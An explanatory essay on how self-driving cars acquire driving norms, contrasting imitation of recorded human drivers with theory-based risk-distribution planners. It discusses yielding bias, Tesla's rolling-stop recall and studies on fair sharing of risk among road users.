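The program starts with a guess at the weights drivers give to risk, delay and line crossing. It calculates how much of each drivers with those weights would accept on average, and compares the result with the recordings. If the recorded drivers took less risk than predicted, it raises the weight on risk. It keeps adjusting the weights until the averages match.

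Engineers can read the resulting weights and change them, which is much harder with a cloned network. But the weights may differ from the drivers' own. With the invented scores from the cyclist example, both sets of weights below reproduce the split of 60, 30 and 10 almost exactly.

| Weight on risk | Weight on delay | Weight on line crossing | Drivers who cross | Drivers who cross if the pass needs twice as much line crossing |
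|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0.15 | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 60% | 36% |

In the top row, drivers don't care about the line at all, while in the bottom row they care about it but mind the delay more. An engineer would need recordings from a different scene to find out which is true. No amount of data will give the cyclist's fright a weight if the designer never included it in the scoring.

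*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper on a driving model from the chip company NVIDIA, calls the objective of copying an expert "only a proxy" for the internal reward function that motivated the expert. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer that function more directly. But drivers can put getting to work on time ahead of a pedestrian's interests, so even a perfect reconstruction of their motives could be a poor standard for a car.

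### How copying changes a norm

If 70% of recorded drivers fail to yield to a pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk, a system that chooses each action as often as drivers did will also fail to yield about 70% of the time. A system that always picks the most common action will fail every time, so the 30% of drivers who yielded have no effect on its behaviour.

An engineer who compared the cars only by how often they match a randomly chosen recorded driver would wrongly pick the one that never yields. It matches 70% of the time, whereas the sampling car matches 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

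Inverse reinforcement learning has the same result if the planner always takes the trajectory with the highest reward. To reproduce recordings in which 30% of drivers yield and 70% drive on, the weights must make the reward for yielding about 0.85 lower, the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3, so the planner never yields. A network trained to output a single speed by minimising squared error averages the two groups instead. If 30% of drivers stop and 70% carry on at 40 km/h, it outputs 28 km/h. No driver chose that speed, and the pedestrian can't tell from it what the car is about to do.

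When every driver yields to pedestrians 30% of the time, an average of 2.3 cars pass before one stops. If self-driving cars that never yield make up half of the traffic, the average rises to 5.7.

All these figures assume that the network can't distinguish between the cases. If drivers yield mainly to people who have already stepped off the kerb, and the network can detect the kerb, a car that picks the most common action in each case will stop for those people and drive past everyone else.

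### Systems that learn to drive end to end

An end-to-end system uses jointly trained networks to turn raw sensor input into the car's motion, without hand-made steps in between. *Alpamayo-R1* describes a growing shift in the industry towards this design. In *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a slide presentation from about 2024, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz class Tesla's system as end-to-end, and Waymo's and Mobileye's as compound systems, which combine separate parts. The two men run Mobileye, so this is a competitor's view of Tesla and Waymo, both of which may have changed their software since.

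Their main complaint about the end-to-end objective is that it favors "common & incorrect" driving over "rare & correct" driving. Their first example is the stop sign, where most drivers slow down without fully stopping. Mobileye's own system separates correct from incorrect driving with an explicit layer called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the set of safe-distance formulas described earlier. These formulas wouldn't solve the stop-sign problem, because a car that rolls through an empty junction keeps a safe distance from everyone. The system would need a separate rule about stopping. Mobileye also runs an end-to-end network, but only as a backup.

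*Context-Aware Intelligent Vehicles* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the University of Michigan and General Motors, reports that learned representations are replacing many hand-tuned rules. In the survey's own scheme, however, machine-readable signals, signs and right-of-way rules still determine which manoeuvres are legal.

But a compound design doesn't guarantee lawful driving. According to School Transportation News' *Autonomous Vehicle Implications*, Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, at least 24 times between the start of the school year and mid-January 2026, and incidents continued after a software recall in December. The article also mentions a federal review of traffic-law violations that covers nearly 2.9 million Teslas. Neither case shows that a car copied a habit from human drivers, since faulty sensing could also explain the violations.

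Alpamayo is a useful example of current imitation learning because NVIDIA has published its design. The model takes in images from several cameras and the car's recent motion, then produces a trajectory for about the next six seconds. NVIDIA reports that it has driven on city streets. As *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains, the part that produces trajectories learns by flow matching. A program mixes a recorded action $a$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

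$$z_t = (1-t)\,\epsilon + t\,a$$

The number $t$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded action). Given the mixture, the network learns to output $a - \epsilon$, the direction from the noise to the action. On the road, it samples a trajectory by starting from fresh noise and following these directions. If most recorded drivers drove past a waiting pedestrian, most starting points will lead to trajectories that do the same, unless later training corrects this.

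Alpamayo also generates an explanation. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) quotes its standing instruction, which is to output its reasoning and then the trajectory. NVIDIA used people and labelling software to prepare reference explanations that tie each driving decision to something visible in the scene. The model first learns to reproduce those explanations, so at this stage its explanations, like its driving, are imitations. NVIDIA then rewards it for good reasoning, for actions that match the reasoning, and for good trajectories.

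NVIDIA reports that its model planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version that outputs only trajectories. In simulation, the car left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. These are the company's own tests, and planning accuracy usually means closeness to what a human driver did. The reward training also improved the match between reasoning and action by 37%, so the two can't have matched reliably before.

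An explanation of a car's action can help an engineer find a fault, such as when the text for a crosswalk scene never mentions the pedestrian. But it is much weaker evidence that the standard behind the action is a good one. For example, when a recorded driver passes someone who is waiting to cross, the person labeling the clip has to give a reason. "Keep speed because the lane is clear" would be accurate, but it would make the driver's failure to yield seem justified.

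### Tesla's rolling stop

Tesla once deliberately programmed a common driving habit into its software. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes a "rolling stop" function that the company released in October 2020. It let cars with the test version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software go through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph without fully stopping.

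The function had seven conditions. The owner had to have enabled it, the junction had to be an all-way stop, and the car had to be travelling below 5.6 mph. The car could not have detected any relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction, and it needed sufficient visibility. Every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition was not met, the car made a full stop.

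Tesla's rolling-stop function followed a written, context-sensitive rule rather than one learned by imitation, but it is still a clear case of driving practice conflicting with the law. The Drive noted that the United States has no federal rule on rolling stops but that most states require a full stop. After meeting the regulator twice in January 2022, Tesla decided to disable the function in all 53,822 cars, although it knew of no related crashes or injuries. The stated reason was that entering a junction without making the required stop may increase the risk of collision.

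Tesla's rule has some merit. From 5.6 mph (9 km/h), a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 1.7 metres, and a full stop protects nobody if the junction is empty. But the rule's conditions depend on what the car detects. If the car misses a cyclist, it also concludes that it may roll, so it doesn't make a full stop when one would have been a useful backup.

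Tesla could remove the behaviour with one software update because engineers had written it as a separate function. If a network had learned the same behaviour from recordings, engineers would have no separate function to switch off. They would have to retrain the network or add a rule on top, then check that nothing else had changed. Mobileye similarly argues against end-to-end driving that developers should be able to fix a repeatable mistake at once without making the rest of the system worse. In 2023 Tesla had to recall 362,758 cars with the same software package, and Fortune (2023) lists incomplete stops among the reasons.

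### From what drivers do to what cars should do

The stop-sign case is one instance of a general objection to learning norms from practice:

1. Recordings show how people drive.
2. The fact that people drive in a certain way doesn't make it right.
3. So recordings alone can't justify the standard that a car learns from them.

The second premise is hard to reject, because few people think that speeding becomes right on a road once most drivers there do it. A learned standard may still be good, but something other than the recordings has to justify it.

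In *Ethics of Self-driving Cars: A Naturalistic Approach*, Arfini, Spinelli and Chiffi (2022) reject purely descriptive methods such as the Moral Machine, along with strict duty-based and purely utilitarian designs. They want a theory that still tells people what they ought to do but draws on the natural sciences and takes account of how people behave. For example, if cars always hit the best-protected person in an unavoidable crash, motorcyclists might stop wearing helmets. Evidence about behaviour helps predict a policy's effects in this case, but it doesn't determine the policy's aim. Arfini and colleagues would divide the decisions among national regulators, manufacturers and buyers, a very different approach from training a car on recordings of human driving.

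Research on yielding shows why the objection matters in practice. Goddard, Kahn and Adkins found in 2015 that American drivers were less likely to yield to Black pedestrians than to White ones, and that Black pedestrians waited 32% longer to cross. Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite this result in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, along with research in which a pedestrian's age and gender also affected drivers. They point out that longer waits can make people impatient enough to take risks, so pedestrians whom drivers yield to less often may also be in more danger.

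A team at the University of Texas at Austin recorded more than 1,000 hours of video at two junctions. Wolman (2025) reports in *Unyielding Bias*, an article from the university, that the footage contained over 20,000 crossings, more than 3,000 of which involved a direct interaction with a driver. Trained students coded each pedestrian's apparent gender, skin tone and housing status. Drivers were less likely to yield to men, people with darker skin, and people who looked homeless, for instance because they were pushing a shopping cart.

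People in these groups also crossed against the signal or outside the crosswalk more often, but the gaps by skin tone and apparent homelessness remained after the researchers controlled for this. The evidence is limited because it comes from two places in one city and the students judged people by appearance. But a car's cameras would record the same appearances. Chandra Bhat, who led the project, expects a car trained on the footage to repeat the pattern.

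A car that learns from human drivers could even exaggerate their bias. Suppose drivers yield to 60% of one group and 45% of another, and the car's network can distinguish the groups. If the car always picks the most common action for each group, it will always yield to the first and never to the second, widening the gap from 15 percentage points to 100.

### Bias in general-purpose models

Some researchers want to guide cars with general-purpose language and vision models, which have learned much about the world from sources other than driving. Yoldas and colleagues tested whether such models yield equally to different pedestrians. They turned street images into 3,157 written scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross. They then asked each language model whether to stop, changing only the description of the pedestrian between versions of a scene.

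One model, Qwen-3, stopped for 61% of pedestrians described as female, 92% of those whose gender wasn't mentioned, and 10% of those described as paralysed. Llama-3.1 almost always stopped, though its rate fell to 95% for paralysed pedestrians. GPT-4o also had high rates, and most of its differences were not statistically significant.

Vision models are harder to test because nobody has photographs of the same street scene with only the pedestrian changed. Yoldas and colleagues instead used images for which the model had answered that the pedestrian meant to cross and that the car needed to stop. They then asked the model whether the car should stop and, separately, what kind of person was in the image. Qwen-2.5-VL stopped for 7% of the people it classified as fair-skinned and none of those it classified as dark-skinned. SPHINX stopped more often for people it classified as Black (20%) than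 for those it classified as White (10%).

These results are worrying, but they don't show that the models inherited drivers' habits. Drivers in Austin yielded less to men than to women, but Qwen-3 did the opposite. The vision results may also reflect differences between the street scenes. A car that relied on any of these models would be dangerous for everyone. Most were small, none was driving a car, and the vision models' typical stopping rates ranged from 1% to 30%, even though each had just answered that stopping was necessary.

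### Better drivers and better data

A designer who accepts the objection can try to improve the recordings, starting with the choice of drivers. A company could train its cars on recordings of professional drivers, or of people who meet something like the "careful and competent" standard in British law. This assumes that the company has a test of good driving that doesn't come from the recordings.

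Crash records are a weak test of which drivers a car should learn from, because crashes are rare and someone who rolls through stop signs may go decades without one. Yielding rates are more informative but can still mislead. Suppose three-quarters of pedestrians are White, and a driver yields to 90% of White pedestrians and 70% of Black ones. Her overall rate is 85%, so she ranks above a driver who yields to 80% of everyone. Excluding drivers also discards data, which does the most harm in rare scenes, where Mobileye argues that networks already learn poorly.

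The designer can also hide information from the network. Yoldas and colleagues suggest removing demographic descriptions because their models tended to stop more often when a scene contained none, although Mistral stopped less often when the text left out gender. Such details are easier to remove from text than from video. The researchers' image-description model mentioned gender unprompted 258 times in 3,346 scenes, and a camera image contains clothes, shopping carts and neighbourhoods that can reveal the demographic information a filter removes.

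Filtering is adequate only if the average treatment is good enough for everyone. If drivers yield to 40% of one group and 20% of another equally large group, a car that learns from them but can't tell the groups apart will yield to 30% of both, which is equal but still bad.

A designer who wants to raise the rate itself has to change what the network learns to do. One way is to give some recordings more weight than others. If 30% of drivers yield and the designer wants a car that samples its actions to yield 90% of the time, each recording of a driver who yields must count as much as 21 recordings of drivers who don't. For a car that picks the most common action, a weight of 2.4 is enough to make it yield every time. Another way is to reward good driving after the imitation stage, as Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz note that developers do with language models. Both methods can work, but the designer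 has to know in advance that 90% is better than 30%. The norm then comes from whoever sets the weights or the reward, and the car learns only the skill of driving from the recordings.

That person may not be impartial. Himmelreich, drawing on Casey (2017), points out that American liability costs could reward more careful driving in rich areas, and the same applies here. Suppose slowing down at a blind crosswalk prevents one injury in every 20 million approaches and costs the company one cent in time. If an injury costs the company $400,000 in a rich neighbourhood, slowing down saves two cents per approach. If an injury costs $100,000 in a poor one, it saves half a cent. A company that set the reward by its own costs would slow its cars only in the rich neighbourhood, even if its recordings were unbiased.

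### What people are entitled to expect

Another reply is that practice can itself be a source of norms, because people on the road rely on one another. If drivers in a city take turns where two lanes merge, each driver plans around it, and a car that doesn't take its turn holds up people who had good reason to expect it to move. Once people reasonably depend on a custom, a self-driving car has a reason to follow it too, even if the custom wasn't right before anyone followed it.

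This is a better answer to the objection than selecting drivers, because it supplies the missing moral premise that a car should respect expectations people are entitled to have. Recordings are good evidence of what people expect, but whether people are entitled to expect it depends on whether the custom is fair to everyone it affects. Drivers are entitled to expect others to take turns at a merge, because that custom treats all drivers alike. A Black pedestrian in Austin may have learned to expect that cars won't stop for him, but his expectation doesn't entitle drivers to keep going.

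Many customs are less clear than either of these. In Futurism's *Waymo Has a Bike Lane Problem*, Christopher White, who runs a cycling group in San Francisco, complains that Waymo cars regularly stop in bike lanes to pick up and drop off passengers. He considers this illegal and unsafe, and says the companies defend it as normal practice and what customers expect. Waymo didn't respond to Futurism's request for comment. In one lawsuit, a cyclist alleges that a Waymo was blocking her lane when its passengers, getting out, hit her with a door and threw her into a second Waymo.

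If White's account is accurate, the defence appeals to the expectations of passengers and leaves out those of cyclists, who expect a bike lane to be clear. Recordings of human drivers wouldn't correct this, because they would include the drivers who stopped in the lane but not the cyclists who had given up using that street.

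## Sharing out risk in ordinary traffic

A self-driving car that stays out of the bike lane still has to decide how far from the lane to drive. Driving close to it makes the car more likely to hit a cyclist, but Krügel (2024) points out in his doctoral dissertation, *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, that driving farther away makes it more likely to hit someone coming the other way. Moving half a metre in either direction shifts risk from one person to another, even when the car breaks no rule and nobody seems to be in danger.

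Risk here means the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do, or $R = p \times H$. In an example with invented numbers, a car passes a cyclist on its right and has a concrete barrier on its left. In position A, it hits a cyclist 8 times in 100 million passes, and half of those collisions seriously injure the cyclist. It hits the barrier 5 times, and one in five of those collisions seriously injures the occupant. Position B is farther from the cyclist, so the car hits a cyclist 6 times and the barrier 15 times, with the same chances of injury per collision.

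| Position | Cyclist's risk | Occupant's risk | Total | Largest individual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | **5** | 4 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 6 | **3** |

A car that minimises total risk takes position A, as does a car that protects only its occupant. A car that minimises the largest risk to any one person takes position B, which injures one fewer cyclist but two more occupants than A per 100 million passes.

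A designer could get every number in the table from traffic and crash records, but she couldn't work out from them which column the car should minimise. Recordings would show which position drivers take, but a driver who takes A may just be protecting herself.

### A price for every outcome

Noah Goodall, a transportation researcher in Virginia, proposed treating such choices as risk management. In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016), he describes a car that lists the possible outcomes of each manoeuvre, multiplies each outcome's magnitude by its probability, adds up the results for each manoeuvre, and compares the totals.

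His main example is a Google patent. A car has stopped behind a large truck that hides the traffic light. Moving into the left lane would give the car a better view, but another vehicle might hit it. The patent assigns a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001% to hitting a pedestrian, for a penalty of 1 point. Being hit from behind has a magnitude of 10,000 and a probability of 0.03%, for a penalty of 3. The penalties for the four kinds of collision total 6.5 points. If the car plans to turn right at the light, the penalty for interfering with that turn is 50 points.

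On these figures, spoiling a planned turn is as bad as a 1 in 2,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian. Goodall warns that the patent's numbers are only examples, but they illustrate an advantage he claims for the method, that anyone who sees the table can object to it. Investigators could trace a crash back to the car's calculations, and engineers could then change a probability or a magnitude.

Goodall also mentions that the US Department of Transportation valued preventing a death at $9.4 million and an hour of a person's travel time at $13.30. In the earlier example of a fleet passing blind crosswalks, slowing down prevented about 36 injuries a year and added about 1,100 hours of delay a day. At $13.30 an hour, that delay costs about $5.3 million a year, so slowing down is worthwhile if preventing an injury is worth more than about $148,000.

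Another advantage is that the calculation always produces a recommendation, even if it is only to carry on. Goodall contrasts this with a car that puts avoiding a collision above everything else. Such a car might accelerate for a 1% chance of avoiding a crash, even if braking would lead to a slow and much less severe one.

He acknowledges that the method is unfair. Another patent describes a self-driving car in the middle lane of a freeway, between a large truck and a small car. The self-driving car moves away from the truck because hitting the truck would be worse. Over millions of miles, people in small cars would have slightly more crashes and truck drivers slightly fewer, and none of them agreed to the exchange. If poorer people tend to own the smaller cars, the software could disadvantage them without anyone intending it.

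Goodall also thinks that the value of a life should rise steeply as death becomes more likely, since people don't stop rescuing trapped miners when the cost passes $9.4 million. This would do little to protect the cyclist. Her risk is 3 or 4 in 100 million, and over such a small range any curve that isn't extremely steep is practically a straight line, so the car would still choose A.

### A planner with five principles

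Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, try to build fairness into the choice of trajectory. Their planner estimates the risk that each candidate trajectory poses to every road user, sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity, and picks the one with the lowest cost from the best level available.

To estimate risk, a neural network predicts where everyone might go, and the planner works out the probability of a collision from the spread of those predictions. It estimates harm from the change in speed that each party would undergo. For person $A$ in a collision with $B$, this is

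$$\Delta v_A = \frac{m_B\,v_{\text{rel}}}{m_A + m_B}$$

where $m$ is mass and $v_{\text{rel}}$ is how fast the two are moving relative to each other, which depends on their speeds and the angle between their directions. Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 50 km/h runs into the back of a cyclist who is doing 25 km/h and weighs 90 kg with her bicycle. Her speed changes by 23.6 km/h and the car's by 1.4 km/h. A formula fitted to US crash data turns the speed change and the point of impact into a number from 0 to 1, based on the chance of a serious injury. It has separate versions for people with a vehicle around them and people without one. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately leave out age, gender and damage to property.

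The planner also has a maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking cyclists would exceed it and staying behind them wouldn't, the car stays behind. If every trajectory exceeds it, the planner chooses one based only on how it shares out the risk. Otherwise, it adds together penalties for risk, discomfort and travel time.

Four principles make up the cost of risk. For $n$ road users with risks $R_i$ and possible harms $H_i$, the terms are:

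- $J_B$, the average of everyone's risk, which follows the utilitarian idea of minimising the total.
- $J_E$, the average difference in risk between two people, which penalises inequality.
- $J_M = (\max_i H_i)^{\gamma}$, the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is. The exponent $\gamma$, which is at least 1, tones this term down.
- $J_R = \sum_i r_i R_i$, a discount for risk to people who are responsible for the danger, where $r_i$ is their share of responsibility, from 0 to just under 1.

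The planner combines them as

$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

In the cyclist example, nobody has done anything wrong, so $J_R$ is zero. $J_B$ is 2.5 for position A and 3 for B, while $J_E$ is 3 for A and 0 for B. The worst possible harm is the same in both positions, because hitting the cyclist would be just as severe in B, though less likely. The car therefore takes position B if $w_E$ is more than a sixth of $w_B$, and position A if it is less.

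$J_M$ ignores probability, so it has no effect on how much room the car leaves when the speed and angle stay the same. This is surprising, because Geisslinger and colleagues trace the term to Rawls and describe it as giving priority to the worst-off. The term mostly rewards driving more slowly near people who would be badly hurt. The planner relies on the equality term to protect the cyclist in position A, who bears the largest risk.

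The discount for responsibility is more controversial. Geisslinger and colleagues defend it partly as a deterrent, since pedestrians who know the car will stop might step out in front of it on purpose. The planner calculates which areas each person can reach physically and legally, and treats someone who would be hit outside those areas as responsible. They leave the size of the discount for each kind of violation to later research. A child who chases a ball into the road also breaks the rules, and if the discount ignores age, as the harm estimate does, she loses as much protection as a reckless adult.

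Geisslinger and colleagues say that the planner never tries to increase a responsible person's risk without benefit to others, but the formula as printed could make it do so. The formula divides by the number of people in $J_B$ but not in $J_R$. With two people present, $J_B$ counts half of the cyclist's risk. If her share of responsibility is 0.6, the planner subtracts more than it added, so increasing her risk improves a trajectory's score on these two terms. Dividing $J_R$ by the number of people would fix this.

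The Technical University of Munich, where the researchers work, reports that they tested the planner in about 2,000 simulated critical scenarios on various types of street in Europe, the United States and China (TUM, 2023). The university's AI ethics institute (IEAI) reports in *autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly* that cyclists and other vulnerable road users faced higher risks when a selfish algorithm drove the car. This is good evidence that a car endangers people less when its planner takes them into account, but weaker evidence for this particular mix of principles, since a planner that only minimised total risk would also take cyclists into account.

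### When principles pull in opposite directions

According to Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) objected that the planner takes some principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other in certain scenarios.

The cyclist example is a small case of this, since the total favours A and equality favours B. Geisslinger and colleagues offer part of an answer. They argue that no single principle is enough and that the weights settle how much each one counts. On that view, conflict between principles is to be expected, as it is when people weigh several duties. But the formula doesn't explain why equality should have a sixth of the total's weight rather than a tenth, and that choice determines who is in more danger. The complaint about context is harder to answer. Rawls proposed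 his principle for the basic institutions of a society, and someone who accepts it there needn't accept it as one term in a sum that also includes braking comfort.

Tolksdorf and colleagues add their own objection that the planner considers risk only from the self-driving car's point of view. They say it ignores how much worse a collision can be for one party than for the other. This criticism seems unfair, because the speed-change formula gives the cyclist and the car very different figures. But they are right that the planner doesn't consider how well other people can see or predict the car.

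### Where people put the car

Krügel and Uhl let members of the public share out the risk. Participants saw a self-driving car between two other road users and dragged it to one of 99 positions. The researchers told them that a collision was very unlikely, that moving the car closer to either road user made hitting that one more likely, and that any collision would kill everyone involved. The chance of a collision was lowest in the middle.

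The scene had 29 versions. The neighbouring cars carried between one and five people, a cyclist sometimes replaced the car on the right, and some participants had to imagine themselves inside the self-driving car. Each of the 1,807 participants, all from Germany, judged one version.

Participants put an empty self-driving car almost exactly in the middle when there was one person on each side. When the numbers were unequal, they moved it towards the side with fewer people, by about two positions for each extra passenger on the other side. Participants who imagined being inside the car did much the same, although leaving the middle made their own death more likely. Krügel and Uhl contrast this with crash dilemmas, where people prefer to ride in cars that protect them whatever the harm to others.

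The results count against minimising the largest individual risk as the only rule. That rule would keep the self-driving car in the middle, because each passenger's chance of dying depends on how close the car is, not on how many others share the vehicle. Participants evidently cared about how many people might die. They also gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one occupant. The cyclist's fragility can't explain this, because every collision was fatal. Krügel and Uhl suggest that the extra room could be justified because cyclists impose less risk on others.

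The researchers recruited a representative sample, but 56% of the 4,104 people failed at least one of two comprehension questions and dropped out of the study, so those who remained may not be representative. They also faced no real danger when they accepted risk in an imaginary car.

Krügel's dissertation describes three related studies with 1,011 participants in the United States. In the version closest to driving, an empty self-driving car reached a narrow stretch of road and had to endanger either five road workers or one. When the chance of an accident was 1% on both sides, 90% of participants chose to endanger the single worker. That share fell gradually as the risk to the five decreased. In a trolley version, the single person was certain to die if the trolley turned. When the group's chance of dying was only 20%, 49% of participants turned the trolley. Krügel reports virtually identical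 answers about the road workers.

At that point the expected number of deaths is the same on both sides, since five times 20% is 100%, so one would expect people who count expected deaths to split evenly. But if everyone had counted that way, nearly all would have chosen the single person until the expected deaths were equal. The gradual fall suggests that participants gave different weights to the number of people and the chance of an accident. It is also some evidence against Himmelreich's worry that verdicts about certain deaths are no guide to verdicts about risk, at least for this kind of case.

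### Claims of different strength

*Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) sets out the Ethical Valence Theory, which starts from each person's claim on the car instead of adding up expected deaths, which treats people as interchangeable. A claim is a reason for the car to treat that person in a certain way, and it is stronger the more badly the person would be hurt. The theory doesn't allow the car to add together several people's claims to outweigh one person's.

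Each person also has a valence, which represents how much priority the public thinks people of that kind should have. Valences could be based on surveys, but the law may limit which traits they can reflect. A German government commission on automated driving ruled out distinctions by age, gender or physical condition, which leaves little more than categories such as "cyclist" and "pedestrian".

A moral profile combines claims and valences. Evans and colleagues give two examples. The "risk-averse altruist" protects whoever has the highest valence, unless the passenger would be severely harmed. The "threshold egoist" protects the passenger, unless someone with a higher valence would be severely harmed. In the theory, a speed change counts as severe at about 25 km/h for a pedestrian and about 28 km/h for someone in a frontal vehicle collision. Suppose the car must hit either a wall or a pedestrian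 with a higher valence than the passenger.

| Impact speed | Severe for the pedestrian | Severe for the passenger | Altruist protects | Egoist protects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | No | No | Pedestrian | Passenger |
| 26 km/h | Yes | No | Pedestrian | Pedestrian |
| 36 km/h | Yes | Yes | Passenger | Pedestrian |

Taken literally, the two profiles reverse their behavior in the worst crashes, so the altruist saves its own passenger and the egoist sacrifices him. A designer would need another rule for crashes where both people face severe harm.

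The theory also applies only when every available action would endanger someone or break a traffic rule. A separate program concerned with performance and efficiency does the rest of the driving, so the theory doesn't cover the choice between positions A and B. But its central idea, comparing individual claims, could be used there. If the cyclist and the occupant have equal valence, the strongest complaint against A is the cyclist's, about a risk of 4, and nobody can complain about a risk above 3 in B. A car that compared claims this way would therefore choose B.

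### Risk from the other side of the windscreen

Tolksdorf and colleagues begin with a self-driving car that overtakes a slower vehicle through its blind spot and then pulls in ahead of it. The car has measured the gap and calculated that the manoeuvre is safe, but the people in the slower vehicle may be frightened because they didn't know it was coming. The researchers' planner estimates two risks for each pair of road users, one from the car's position and one from the other person's. The second estimate rises when that person can't easily predict what the car will do.

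They compared three ways of driving. The egoistic car minimises risk from its own point of view, the altruistic car minimises risk from everyone else's, and the collective car minimises the average of the two. All three also try to keep to their route and speed. The researchers simulated 683 scenes: 547 T-junctions, 71 merges and 65 scenes from recordings of a US highway. They ran each scene seven times to cover the three ways of driving and three levels of uncertainty about the car's movements.

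Compared with the egoistic car, the collective car took on 7.5% to 8.7% more risk and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. In one T-junction scene, the egoistic car turned in front of an approaching vehicle, while the collective car let it pass. In a merging scene, the collective car took a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its movements well, and waited for a larger one when they couldn't. The altruistic car had the worst overall result, because it exposed itself to a lot of risk without consistently making others much safer.

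The other vehicles in these simulations followed fixed paths and didn't react to the car. The researchers also chose the levels of uncertainty by hand, because models of how other drivers see a self-driving car are still at an early stage.

Tolksdorf and colleagues describe the collective approach as balancing everyone's risks, but its formula minimises the sum of both sides' risks. With the numbers from the cyclist example, the egoistic car takes position A, the altruistic car takes B, and the collective car takes A because the average risk is 2.5 there and 3 in B. In the simulations, minimising the total happened to spread the risk fairly well, but the formula wouldn't prevent a car from leaving one person with most of it.

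### Training a car to stay under a limit

In the planners above, an engineer writes the formula and the car evaluates it on the road. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, use the formula during training instead. Their system, EthicAR, learns by trial and error in simulation. It earns rewards for keeping up its speed, making progress and arriving, and loses points for collisions, for leaving the road and for jerky driving. It also incurs an ethical cost, made up of three terms from Geisslinger and colleagues: average risk, inequality and worst harm. Training looks for the behaviour $\pi$ with the highest expected reward $J(\pi)$ whose expected cost $D(\pi)$ stays within a limit $\eta$:

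$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(\pi) \le \eta$$

The designer chooses a limit on the ethical cost, and the program works out how heavily to penalise risk to meet it. The penalty rises when the cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. The designer doesn't have to set the trade-off between risk and speed directly, but she still has to choose the limit and the weights inside the ethical cost. Because dangerous moments were rare, the program also replayed the most informative ones more often to help the system learn from them.

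Li and Okhrin trained the system on 1,300 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo and tested it on 75 others. For comparison, they trained a selfish version whose cost included only risk to the car itself, and a standard version with no risk cost.

| Version | Average risk to others | Average risk to the car |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Selfish, limit 0.6 | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Ethical, limit 0.6 | 0.071 | 0.029 |
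| Selfish, limit 0.75 | 0.157 | 0.044 |
| Ethical, limit 0.75 | 0.088 | 0.031 |
| Selfish, limit 1.0 | 0.119 | 0.025 |
| Ethical, limit 1.0 | 0.099 | 0.031 |

Li and Okhrin emphasise that caring about others also made the car itself safer, which was true at the two stricter limits but not at the loosest, where the selfish car was safer for itself. Most of the improvement for other people came from including any risk cost, even a selfish one, since a car that avoids being hit also avoids hitting others. The extra benefit of the ethical version is less certain because results varied widely between scenes. At a limit of 0.6, for example, the standard deviation of its risk to others was 0.074, larger than the average. The limits also apply to different costs in the two versions, so the same number may be stricter for one than for the other.

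In one test, the car was behind a cyclist on a two-way road, with dense traffic in the opposite lane. The standard version tried to overtake and left an uncomfortably small gap. The ethical version stayed behind the cyclist throughout, although its objective function gave cyclists no special protection. The simulation supplied everyone's exact position, and the risk estimates used the actual future paths of pedestrians and cyclists with some noise added, information that no car on a real road could have.

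### Source and form again

Several of these methods use recorded traffic, but that doesn't make a method bottom-up if the recordings only provide test scenes or estimates of harm, because its standard then comes from somewhere else. The table below applies the two questions from the start, about where a car's standards come from and what form they take.

| Work | Source of the standard | Form |
|---|---|---|
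| Goodall | Mainly theory (utilitarian) | Written |
| Geisslinger and colleagues | Theory (several principles) | Written |
| Tolksdorf and colleagues | Theory (everyone's risk counts) | Written |
| Li and Okhrin | Theory (terms from Geisslinger and colleagues) | Learned |
| Evans and colleagues | Theory for claims, public attitudes for valences | Written |
| Krügel and Uhl | Judgments about traffic scenes | Open |

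Li and Okhrin's system is a real example of the less familiar combination, in which a car learns its behaviour but takes its standards from theory. The source of its ethics is therefore top-down, although people might call the system a hybrid because it combines a moral formula with machine learning.

The Ethical Valence Theory is a hybrid because its structure comes from moral theory and its valences can come from surveys. Geisslinger and colleagues call their framework top-down but leave room for "bottom-up modifications" to suit different cultures or uses. The weights are an obvious place to make them. If most people who are shown positions A and B prefer B, the equality weight should be more than a sixth of the weight on average risk. Comparing more pairs of positions would narrow the range for that weight. Goodall likewise allows engineers to adjust magnitudes until the car drives in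 a way that seems reasonable, which brings road practice into a utilitarian formula.

Krügel and Uhl come closest to a bottom-up method. They suggest training a driving algorithm on the value judgments of a representative sample to build "aggregate consensus". An average isn't quite a consensus, though, since it can fall at a position nobody chose.

### Does a bottom-up design need a theory of fair risk?

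Every trajectory a car takes exposes each person nearby to some risk, whether or not anyone calculated it. A car that copies human drivers leaves cyclists as much room as those drivers did, and a car with a clearance rule leaves them the distance the rule specifies. One could conclude that every workable bottom-up design needs a theory of fair risk, because without one its designers are distributing risk without a way to judge whether the distribution is fair.

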